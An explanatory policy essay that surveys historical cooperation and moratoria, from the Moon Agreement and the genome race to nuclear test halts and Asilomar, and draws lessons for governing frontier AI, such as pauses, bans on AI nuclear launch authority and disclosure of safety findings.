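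The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a joint crewed flight at the 1972 Moscow summit where they signed SALT I. In July 1975 an Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft docked for about two days, using a mechanism that engineers from both countries had designed together. The mission was much more modest than Kennedy's proposal, and by then the Americans had landed on the Moon six times and the race to get there was over. Apollo-Soyuz shows that rivals can share sensitive engineering once a race is over. Relations soon worsened, and President Reagan let the cooperation agreement lapse in 1982, although Russia later became a main partner in the International Space Station.

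### Why did the Moon Agreement fail?

The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further than the Outer Space Treaty by setting rules for sharing the Moon's resources. It called them "the common heritage of mankind", and its parties would set up an international system to manage mining once it became feasible. The system was meant partly to share the benefits fairly, with special attention to developing countries and to those that had contributed to exploration. *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition?* (Fukushima and Akiyama, 2026) identifies these provisions as among the focal points of the negotiations.

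According to *Equitable sharing of benefits of space resources* (Beldavs), the General Assembly adopted the agreement without a vote, and the United States had introduced the phrase "common heritage" in 1972. But American business and space enthusiasts soon turned against the agreement. The L-5 Society, which wanted people to live in space, hired a lawyer, Leigh Ratiner, to lobby the Senate. Ratiner asked what company would invest billions before it knew the rules for mining. Alexander Haig, then president of the aerospace company United Technologies, warned that developing countries would demand access to technology as well as minerals, according to *Stairway to Heaven?* (Buono, 2025). The Reagan administration opposed the agreement, and no president ever sent it to the Senate.

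The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists only 17 parties, not including the United States, Russia or China. India and France signed but never ratified. According to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*, Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, becoming the first state to withdraw from any of the five UN space treaties.

The Moon Agreement failed because its benefit-sharing provision would have let other countries claim part of the return, while the countries able to reach the Moon bore the cost and risk. The Outer Space Treaty also promised that exploration would benefit all countries, but it created no body to collect or distribute anything. The Moon Agreement left the details to a later conference, so investors also could not tell whether they would owe a small fee or most of their profit. The space powers lost nothing by refusing to join, since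 nobody could yet mine the Moon.

Supporters had argued that rules would be easier to agree on before mining was possible. The same argument had worked for the Outer Space Treaty, so acting early is evidently not enough. In 1979 negotiators asked the superpowers to share wealth they hoped to have, which was harder to accept than giving up weapons they did not much want, as they had done in 1967.

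### Rules for a second Moon race

The United States has since turned to looser arrangements. The Artemis Accords, which it launched with seven other countries in October 2020, are non-binding principles for exploring the Moon. More than 50 countries have signed them, accepting that mining does not in itself amount to claiming territory. Signatories may also announce "safety zones" around their operations, but O'Brien argues in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?* that any zone that excludes others violates Article II of the Outer Space Treaty.

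China and Russia have not signed the Artemis Accords. In 2021 they announced a rival project, the International Lunar Research Station, and they hope to have a basic base near the Moon's south pole by about 2035. More than ten countries have joined the project, and a few of them, including Thailand, have also signed the Accords. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, considers new space treaties politically unrealistic because too many national interests compete and governments are retreating from binding rules. China, Russia and the United States all remain parties to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, so they would share some legal rules if their bases end up close together.

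The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is also under strain. In 2024 the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which Vladimir Putin denied. That April the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban and call on states not to develop such weapons. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia said the Council should oppose all weapons in space, not only weapons of mass destruction. The treaty bans states from putting a nuclear weapon in orbit but does not clearly forbid them to develop one, so Russia could finish building the weapon on the ground and still claim to comply.

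Porteous argues that modern sensors and spacecraft could now inspect satellites, and that the remaining obstacles are political. That may be too optimistic about the sensors, because radiation weakens with the square of distance. An inspecting spacecraft would probably have to fly very close to a satellite whose owner might not want it there. In 1963 the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, wrote that unforeseen events might make "additional assurance" desirable, but the parties have not added any in the more than 60 years since.

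### Did the treaty ban only what nobody wanted?

The historian Walter McDougall called the Outer Space Treaty "all show and no substance" as a way to keep weapons out of space. Much of the evidence supports him. In 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said publicly that stationing nuclear weapons in orbit was not a rational strategy for the foreseeable future. Ground and submarine missiles were cheaper and more accurate. India and Mongolia wanted to ban conventional weapons in space as well, but the superpowers left them out of the ban, along with spy satellites and most anti-satellite weapons. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate that American military activity in space would probably increase.

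Officials within a government can disagree about which weapons to build. The US Air Force had studied orbital bombers and bases on the Moon, and the Joint Chiefs thought that orbital weapons might soon compete with ground-based missiles. The Soviet Union had started three programmes for fractional orbital bombardment systems (FOBS). Each country also had reason to build orbital weapons if it thought the other was building them. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit gave officials who opposed them a strong argument against colleagues who wanted them. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators that world opinion would restrain a state considering breaking the treaty.

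The treaty probably prevented little in the 1960s, when orbital bombs were a poor investment anyway. It may matter more now, because modern economies depend on satellites and a nuclear explosion in orbit could do far more damage than Starfish Prime did. If Russia does want a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, the treaty forbids something it would otherwise do, and other governments can object that Moscow has already promised not to do it. The 2024 veto suggests that the same ban would be much harder to negotiate today.

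A pause on frontier AI would be closer to asking both superpowers to cancel their Moon programmes than to an early ban, because companies are already investing heavily in frontier AI and expect to profit from it. A cap set well above today's largest training runs would restrict developers less at first. But those who expected to reach it soon might oppose it for the same reasons aerospace companies opposed the Moon Agreement.

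A better candidate is a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. No government is known to want AI to have this power, each would be alarmed if a rival gave it to AI, and no industry depends on it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision. Their statement, like Resolution 1884, was not binding and provided for no inspections. Governments could also ban AI systems designed to spread across other people's computers without permission, before anyone builds a business or a military plan around them.

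Such bans would also need careful definitions, because a state could keep a human in charge of its nuclear weapons in peacetime while building software ready to take over in a crisis, much as the Soviet Union could keep an orbital missile in its silo until a war.

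## How was the race to sequence the human genome settled?

The genome race ended without a treaty. The public Human Genome Project and its commercial rival, Celera, argued mostly about who would control the result. Both wanted to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA. 1990s machines could read only 500 to 1,000 letters at a time, so laboratories read many overlapping fragments and pieced them together into longer stretches called assemblies.

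### The Bermuda Principles

In February 1996 about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the Human Genome Project's sequencing, 99% of which remained to be done. They agreed that large publicly funded centres should give away all the human sequence they produced. The agreement, as worded in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*, called for centres to release assemblies "as soon as possible" and submit finished sequence to the public databases immediately. It provided for automatic daily release of assemblies longer than 1,000 letters only "in some centres", although people often call it a 24-hour rule.

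The proposal to release data daily came from John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who were sequencing the DNA of a worm, *C. elegans*. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the practice to worm researchers, who had long shared unpublished results. Sharing helped laboratories avoid sequencing the same stretch twice and catch each other's mistakes. It also kept the big centres from exploiting the data before smaller laboratories saw it.

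Sulston and Waterston also wanted to stop companies from patenting fragments of genes whose function nobody knew. A patent office should reject a claim to something already public, so posting a sequence overnight made it much harder to patent. The principles did not rule out patents on inventions based on a gene, such as a drug or a diagnostic test.

Some leading scientists disliked the idea. Maynard Olson, who boycotted the meeting, thought a laboratory needed more than a day to find out whether its machines were working. Craig Venter, who then ran a non-profit sequencing institute, argued in *Science* that researchers should be cautious about releasing unreviewed data. One attendee said many colleagues were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis".

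### How the funders enforced the rule

The participants endorsed the principles by a show of hands. They voted in a personal capacity, and most had no authority to commit the agencies that funded them. The rule gained force later, when the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made rapid release a condition of their grants. The two paid for about 90% of the project's human sequencing and, according to Maxson Jones and colleagues, could have sequenced the whole genome without anyone else.

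The NIH had less power over patents. The US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies keep the rights to inventions they make with federal money, so the agency could only discourage its grantees from patenting raw sequence and warn them that it would monitor what they did.

Peer pressure also helped hold laboratories to their promise of rapid release. From 1997 a centre could reserve a region of the genome for at most a year, and could claim only about three times as much sequence as it had released the year before. A laboratory that withheld its data therefore lost its right to claim new regions. Cheating was also easy to see, because others could check whether the sequence had appeared online. Even so, some centres released data only every three months in 1997, mostly for technical reasons. Laboratories generally kept the promise, but many missed the daily target.

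Other countries found the rule harder to accept. American inventors could still apply for a patent up to a year after publishing, but in much of the rest of the world publication ended the chance at once. Germany, Japan and France all wanted their genome research to produce patents, and their scientists had to negotiate exceptions:

- **Germany** let laboratories keep data confidential for up to six months and then gave a group of German companies three months' privileged access. In March 1997 two American officials, Francis Collins of the NIH and Ari Patrinos of the Department of Energy, warned the research ministry that this put Germany outside the project. One leading German sequencer threatened to refuse a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories, though other German genome laboratories stayed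 under the old rule until 2004.
- **Japan** reviewed finished sequence before release, which could delay it by up to six months. After a similar letter in 1998, the funding agency let its main sequencing team follow the Bermuda rule under an unwritten understanding.
- **France** released the human sequence from its national centre daily, but the centre's director could not promise the same for work with outside laboratories.

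China joined in 1999, after its funders accepted daily release. Michael Morgan, who managed the Wellcome Trust's part of the project, recalls in *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* (2011) that members had to agree to the principles to stay in the sequencing "club". The threat of exclusion was credible because the club's two main funders did not need the other members, who badly wanted to belong.

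### Celera's challenge

This leverage did not work on Celera, which had its own money. In May 1998 Perkin-Elmer (1998), whose subsidiary made the sequencing machines that most laboratories used, announced that it would form the company with Venter to sequence the genome within three years. The public project had sequenced about 3% by then. Human Genome News' *Private-Sector Sequencing Planned* (1998) put the cost at $300 million, a tenth of the public project's budget. The company would release data every three months instead of daily and seek patents on 100 to 300 regions.

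Celera planned to save time by skipping the mapping step. The public project first broke the genome into pieces about 150,000 letters long, mapped where each belonged, and then sequenced them one at a time. Celera would break the whole genome into millions of small fragments and have a computer put them back in order. This was riskier because about half of human DNA consists of repeated sequences, and a fragment from one repeat can seem to fit in many places. Celera could also download all the data the public project posted.

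Venter suggested that the public scientists leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse. Sulston recalls in *The Common Thread* (2002) that he saw an attempt to control the genome for profit and doubted that Celera could stay in business if it gave its data away. In June 1998 a committee of Congress asked whether the public project was still worth paying for. Collins pointed out that Celera's promise to release data was not binding and that shareholders could change their minds. The public project's daily release of data, which had divided his colleagues two years earlier, became a main argument for continuing the project.

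The public side then sped up. Within days of Celera's launch, the Wellcome Trust committed about $200 million more, according to the Financial Times' *Rival strategies race to unravel genetic code* (1998). Sulston, however, had been preparing the request for months. The project concentrated its work in five large centres and bought the same new machines as Celera. It moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and added a "working draft" by the end of 2001, according to The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*. Only months before, the project's scientists had dismissed Celera's plan as a rough draft full of holes. Competition pushed them to release a less careful version first, though they later finished the careful one.

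### Talks fail, and a mediator tries again

By late 1999 Celera was doing so well that leaders of the public project wanted to combine the two efforts. The sides met on 29 December at Dulles airport, near Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rush to Crack Genetic Code Breeds Trouble*, the public negotiators were more flexible than their principles suggested, offering Celera exclusive commercial rights over the merged data for six to 12 months. Celera wanted five years (up to four, according to the Sanger Institute's *Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership* (2000)) and rights over products such as DNA chips, which test thousands of genes at once.

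The public side set out its objections in a letter dated 28 February 2000, and the Wellcome Trust released it to the press a week later. Tony White, the head of Celera's parent company, called the release "slimy". Venter replied that Celera had only wanted to stop other database companies from selling its data as their own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Stands Fast on Retaining Genetic Data*. *Rivals in the Race to Decode Human DNA Agree to Cooperate* reported that Norton Zinder, a geneticist who advised Celera, thought the December meeting had lacked a referee who could take both men "by the scruff of the neck".

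On 14 March President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, declared that "raw fundamental data on the human genome" should be free to scientists everywhere. The three-paragraph *Joint Statement by President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair* (The White House, 2000) imposed no obligations and supported patents on gene-based inventions. But the White House press secretary misunderstood it, investors thought the two leaders opposed all gene patents, and biotechnology shares plunged. According to Bioprocess Online (2000), Celera lost about a fifth of its value, even though it immediately said it agreed with the statement. Clinton's science adviser insisted that the timing had nothing to do with the failed talks.

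The quarrel continued into April, when Collins publicly accused Celera of checking its data three times instead of the promised ten, The Washington Times (2000) reported. But both men had reasons to settle. Colleagues were pressing Collins to make peace, and Venter had seen that bad publicity could hurt Celera's share price. Clinton had told his science adviser in a note to "Fix it…make these guys work together", according to Time.

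Collins telephoned Patrinos in late April and asked him to arrange a meeting with Venter. Patrinos ran the Department of Energy's share of the public project, but he had doubts about nightly release and had considered working with Celera in 1998, which may have made him easier for Venter to trust. On 7 May the three met at Patrinos's house over beer and pizza. They met three more times, the last a few days before the announcement. Nature's *When the White House knew how to do diplomacy* (2020) also credits Eric Lander, who led one of the project's largest centres, with helping to broker the deal.

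### What each side conceded

On 26 June 2000 Collins and Venter stood beside Clinton at the White House and announced that both teams had drafted the genome, though neither had finished. Collins said the public project had mapped fragments covering 97% of the genome and sequenced 85%. Both sides had changed what counted as finishing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Reach Milestone in Mapping of Human Genome*, and White House aides had been told to say "cooperation" but never "collaboration".

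The truce was much less ambitious than the merger that had failed in December:

| | Public offer, December 1999 | Celera's demand, December 1999 | What happened in 2000 and 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Merge the two sets | Merge them, including later public improvements | Each side kept its own |
| **Commercial rights** | Exclusive to Celera for 6–12 months | Exclusive for four or five years | Celera sold access to its version; the public version stayed free |
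| **Distribution** | Non-commercial websites | Celera's website only | Each side used its own |
| **Publication** | One joint paper | Its own paper if talks failed | Separate papers, published together |

The public project agreed to share credit with Celera, a rival that had used its data. Celera agreed to let academic scientists see its sequence once it published, and both sides accepted that a gene deserved a patent only when its function was known. They also promised to hold a joint conference and to stop insulting each other in public. Neither side had to slow down or change its methods.

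The truce partly broke down when the papers appeared a day apart in February 2001, the public project's in *Nature* and Celera's in *Science*. Scientists normally deposit a sequence in a public database when they publish it, but *Science* let Celera keep the data on its own website. Academics could use it for free, within limits, while most other users who wanted more than a million letters needed an expensive subscription. Celera never made the quarterly data releases it had promised in 1998.

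The rivals also disagreed over whether Celera had sequenced the genome by itself. At the *White House Press Briefing* (2000), Venter told reporters that Celera had done so "independently", although the company acknowledged in a news release that it had used public data to assemble the draft. Lander and others argued that Celera's method would not have worked without that data, and the two sides were still publishing rebuttals in 2003.

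Celera eventually put its sequence in the public database. Economist Heidi Williams later compared genes that were free from the start with genes that Celera had held for a time. Maxson Jones and colleagues report that she found scientists cited the free genes 20–30% more and companies developed more diagnostic tests from them. Open release therefore seems to have increased commercial use as well as research.

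Two funders set a standard for the laboratories they paid, and a mediator later arranged for the rivals to finish together. The genome race had no treaty, pause or inspectors. Geneticists had halted some gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s, but neither side proposed to halt sequencing. The standard had more effect than the mediation, because without it Celera might have had the only complete sequence and much more power to charge for it. Both drafts were nearly done by May 2000, and the mediation succeeded because the rivals were then competing only for credit, which two teams can share.

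### Ethics, discrimination and patents

The American part of the project set aside 3% of its budget, later 5%, to study the ethical, legal and social implications of its work. This programme paid for research and advice but had no power to stop a laboratory from doing anything.

In 1997 UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, unanimously adopted a Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights. It called the genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense", opposed profit from the genome in its natural state and rejected the cloning of human beings. The declaration was not binding. Unlike the Moon Agreement, whose similar phrase about common heritage had alarmed investors, it set up no system for dividing the proceeds, so governments gave up little by supporting it.

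Binding law came later, from national governments. Venter, who disagreed with Collins about much else, joined him in calling for a ban on genetic discrimination and backed a bill in Congress, according to California Healthline's *Venter, Insurance Industry Face Off on Genetic Discrimination Bill*. Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 2008. It bars health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them, but does not cover life or disability insurance.

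The US patent office tightened its rules in 2001, requiring applicants to show a specific and credible use for a gene. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody could patent naturally occurring DNA just by isolating it, although companies could still patent certain laboratory-made copies. By then the sequence had been public for a decade. Both decisions addressed how people used the genome and did not affect how fast anyone sequenced it.

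### Is the genome project a model for AI?

In Stanford Social Innovation Review, the policy analyst Lilian Coral argues that likening AI to nuclear weapons has led governments to hoard it in pursuit of national supremacy, which makes it harder to regulate. She would prefer a public effort like the genome project, led by the United States but open to other countries. Governments and companies would hold a meeting like the one in Bermuda to agree on rules for releasing large language models and keeping them open. Public money would pay for ethics research and an open model for civic use.

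The history supports part of this. The public project limited Celera's power by giving away a rival genome sequence, without regulating the company. A good public AI model might do the same to companies that charge for theirs, and it would not need their consent.

However, Coral overstates what happened in Bermuda when she writes that governments agreed to release data within 24 hours. Scientists and officials voted as individuals, and two funders did most of the enforcing. She also cites an estimate that the project returned $141 to the US economy for every dollar spent. That figure is based on the output of a whole industry, some of which would have grown up anyway because Celera was sequencing the same genome.

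Funders have less leverage over frontier AI. Its leading developers are companies that raise their own money, so most are more like Celera than a university laboratory with an NIH grant. Another difference, which Coral acknowledges, is that AI has no neat endpoint. Collins and Venter could declare a tie because the genome has a fixed length and both teams had covered most of it, but two AI developers who declared a tie would soon have to resume competing.

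The most serious objection is that publishing an AI model can be more dangerous than publishing the genome. The human genome sequence is a reference work, and a person who downloads it still needs years of skilled work to do much good or harm with it, whereas a trained AI model can carry out tasks for its user immediately. If a model can help someone break into computers or make a weapon, publishing its weights makes that help permanently available to everyone. This is already a practical concern, because the best open models trail closed ones in hacking skill by only a few months.

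Geneticists have also had to decide whether to publish information that could be dangerous. In 2005 American scientists published the complete genome of the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy, writing in The New York Times, called this "extremely foolish" and compared the sequence to the design of a weapon. The researchers replied that publication would help others develop vaccines and drugs, and a government advisory board had supported it. The Bermuda Principles offer no guidance on such cases because they dealt with human DNA, which is not infectious.

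Supporters of open AI models answer that outside researchers need the weights to find flaws, and that secrecy would leave a few companies with enormous power. Sulston also feared monopoly. The argument is convincing for models whose abilities are already widely available, and Coral's civic model could be one. It is much weaker for a model with a dangerous ability that no public model has, because others may not have time to prepare a defence.

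Developers could instead share only what they learn about safety, such as test results, accidents and methods of controlling a model. This avoids most of the objection. It also removes the problem of free-riding, which annoyed the public genome scientists when Celera gained an advantage by using their data without contributing its own. A company that copies a rival's safety method makes its own models safer, which is the purpose of sharing it.

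Some safety findings are still dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help design a pathogen also shows others how to do it. Other findings make models more capable as well as safer. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. Risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer, could also cancel some of the benefit.

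Computer security offers a better timetable for disclosing AI flaws than Bermuda's. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and publish later, often after 90 days. AI developers could likewise warn one another at once about a dangerous flaw, publish the general lesson soon afterwards and withhold the details that would help an attacker. Governments and charities that pay for safety research could make this a condition of their grants, as the NIH and the Wellcome Trust did with sequence data. But many of the most important findings will come from companies testing their own unreleased models, and no grant condition would oblige them to report a failure that might embarrass them or delay a launch.

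## Have moratoria on tests and research held?

Neither side in the genome race ever stopped sequencing, but governments and scientists have halted other work, from nuclear explosions to experiments on viruses.

| Pause | Who stopped | What they stopped | Length | How others could check | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear tests, 1958** | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | All nuclear explosions | 34 months | Each government's own instruments | Over 200 tests, then a partial ban |
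| **Nuclear tests, 1990s** | The five nuclear powers in the NPT | All nuclear explosions | About 30 years so far | A worldwide network of sensors | A treaty not yet in force |
| **Gene splicing, 1974** | Molecular biologists | Two kinds of experiment | 7 months | Colleagues and funders | Safety guidelines |
| **Gain-of-function, 2014** | Laboratories with US government money | Work that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | 38 months | The funding agency | Review before funding |
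| **Heritable genome editing, 2015** | Most geneticists | Pregnancies with edited embryos | 11 years so far, with one known breach | Ethics boards and colleagues | National bans |
| **Anti-satellite missiles, 2022** | The United States and about three dozen other countries | Tests that destroy a satellite | Over 4 years so far | Radar | A non-binding UN resolution |
| **Mirror bacteria, 2024** | Scientists who had been working towards them | Attempts to build one | 2 years so far | No system yet | Nothing binding yet |

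### The test halt of 1958 to 1961

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests had caused protests around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to its tests, which put pressure on President Eisenhower to follow.

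Before agreeing to stop testing, Eisenhower wanted to know whether cheating could be detected. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and designed a network of 170 control posts. They thought it could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15 kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries rushed through a last series of tests that autumn and then stopped.

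Nobody built the 170 posts, and the talks on a permanent ban stalled over inspection. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, while the Soviets wanted a veto over each visit. New American data then suggested that the Geneva scientists had badly underestimated how hard it was to tell a test from an earthquake. The data were wrong, as Burr and Montford note, but they helped prolong the dispute. The two sides had nearly agreed on a partial deal by May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

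By then the halt was already weak. Eisenhower's pledge had expired at the end of 1959, after which he promised only to give notice before testing again. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official record of President Kennedy's arms-control policy, reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged him to resume testing and that some officials suspected the Soviets had already done so in secret.

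On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it set off a bomb two days later. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as the three powers had exploded in the air in the six years before the halt.

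Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July to prepare for new tests, while his diplomats were still negotiating. The halt stopped explosions but not the design and preparation of new bombs, so both countries had a backlog to test when it ended. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin later argued that the Soviet Union had to resume testing because a halt would have preserved the American lead. The argument was convenient for him, but the Soviets had also made it against the Baruch Plan.

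### A treaty that moved testing underground

Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept seeking a complete ban, and the dispute narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. The Americans at first wanted 20, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They came down to between eight and ten, and Kennedy would have considered five. Khrushchev offered two or three, then withdrew the offer in July 1963. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

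The negotiators then dropped underground tests from the proposed ban, because only these were hard for outsiders to detect. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and needed no inspectors. Its withdrawal clause was much like the one in the later NPT. France and China refused to join. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

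The three signatories kept to the treaty, which greatly reduced fallout but did not slow weapons development. The Pentagon began preparing larger underground tests the same month, and about three-quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place underground. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty contributed to the arms race by making underground tests routine. It also removed much of the fallout that had prompted street protests, and governments took another 33 years to agree on a complete ban.

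### Thirty years with few explosions

Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. President Reagan did not join, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after 18 months. Moratoria worked much better as the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, and Congress forced President Bush to stop American tests in 1992. France and China each finished one last series in 1996.

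The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, however small. *30 years later* (2026), from the doctors' anti-nuclear campaign IPPNW, reports that negotiations in Geneva ended without the required unanimity, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. The treaty can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

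Even so, testing almost stopped. Floyd (2026), who heads the organisation preparing for the treaty, told the UN in August that monitors had detected fewer than 12 announced tests in three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The signatories built the monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to take effect. Its 308 stations detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The designers aimed to detect explosions of one kiloton, and the network can now detect explosions about half that size.

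Small nuclear tests are hard to verify because only an on-site inspection could settle what caused a faint tremor, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not allow inspections until it takes effect. In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of holding a secret test on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled the shock by decoupling, which can involve exploding a bomb in a large cavity.

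Floyd replied that the network had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear test (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). Eleven days later he added that the sensors had picked up two tiny tremors, 12 seconds apart, that were far too small to identify from the network's data alone (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026). China called the accusation an outright lie. IPPNW states that all signatories are complying, but these instruments cannot prove that.

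In October 2025, President Trump wrote that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon explained that this did not mean explosions, but in February 2026 another official said that the United States was ready to match the alleged Chinese and Russian tests (Tandon 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). Vladimir Putin told his military to prepare options and said that Russia would test only if the United States did. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider 2026) defends the order, relying on the charge that Russia and China have broken their own moratoria.

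The military argument against resuming tests is strong. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) points out that the United States and Russia have the most test data and the best simulations, so they would lose most if others began testing again. The United States has conducted more than 1,000 tests and China only 45. American officials have also certified every year since 1996 that the arsenal does not need explosive tests.

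*The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that no country was openly violating the test ban in October 2026. It urges the nuclear powers to voluntarily let experts monitor their old test sites. Neutron detectors could show whether an experiment had started a self-sustaining chain reaction. Without such access, harmless work looks suspicious. On 30 September the NNSA, the American nuclear weapons agency, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small tests (NNSA, 2026). Rusten reports that Russia and others had questioned similar experiments in 2023 and 2024. American and Chinese officials have discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China raised first, according to *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (CNA, 2026).

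### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Most other work with recombinant DNA continued. Historians have found no clear violation, although the signers had no power to punish anyone. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of them depended on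 public grants.

The letter also planned for the end of the halt by asking the NIH to draft safety rules and calling for an international meeting early the next year. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits. The NIH turned these terms into guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. It began relaxing them within three years, as no harm appeared.

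Critics say Asilomar succeeded because little money was at stake yet. Berg made a similar point in a 2008 essay in *Nature*. He recalled that most of the scientists had worked in public institutions, and warned that it may be too late for such a meeting once company scientists dominate a field.

The dates support him. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened in April 1976, and one of its founders, Herbert Boyer, had signed the 1974 letter. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, an obvious commercial product, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although most said they would follow them.

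But some money was at stake during the halt, as were careers and prizes. Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, and the patents eventually earned it and the University of California more than $200 million. Scientists lost little by waiting, mainly because the halt was short and narrow and everyone knew when the meeting would take place. The critics are right that Asilomar is weak evidence about industries with billions already invested. It is also weak evidence about what scientists would do if a danger turned out to be real, since the NIH repeatedly loosened the rules, which made them easier to obey.

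### Viruses and the problem of definition

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The controversial kind makes viruses more dangerous to learn how pandemics might start. In 2011, Dutch and American teams made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, then extended the halt to a year while governments wrote rules.

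After several accidents at American government laboratories, the White House imposed a broader pause in October 2014. The government cut off new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals, and asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten. The pause did not apply to research with private or foreign funding.

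Deciding which research the pause covered was difficult. In 2016 the NIH concluded that the pause did not apply to experiments it was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. Scientists and politicians still argue over that decision.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department set up a panel to weigh the risks and benefits of such experiments before funding them. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects, partly because the agencies that wanted to fund the work decided which proposals to send it. A wider policy was due to start in May 2025, but that month President Trump replaced it with an order that suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote new rules. They missed their September deadline. Funding stopped quickly both times because one government controlled it, but writing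 rules to follow the pause was much harder.

### Edited babies

Changes to an embryo's DNA can pass to all its descendants. In December 2015, the organisers of a summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed, but they had no means of enforcing this.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Chinese investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none warned the public. A Chinese court jailed him for three years.

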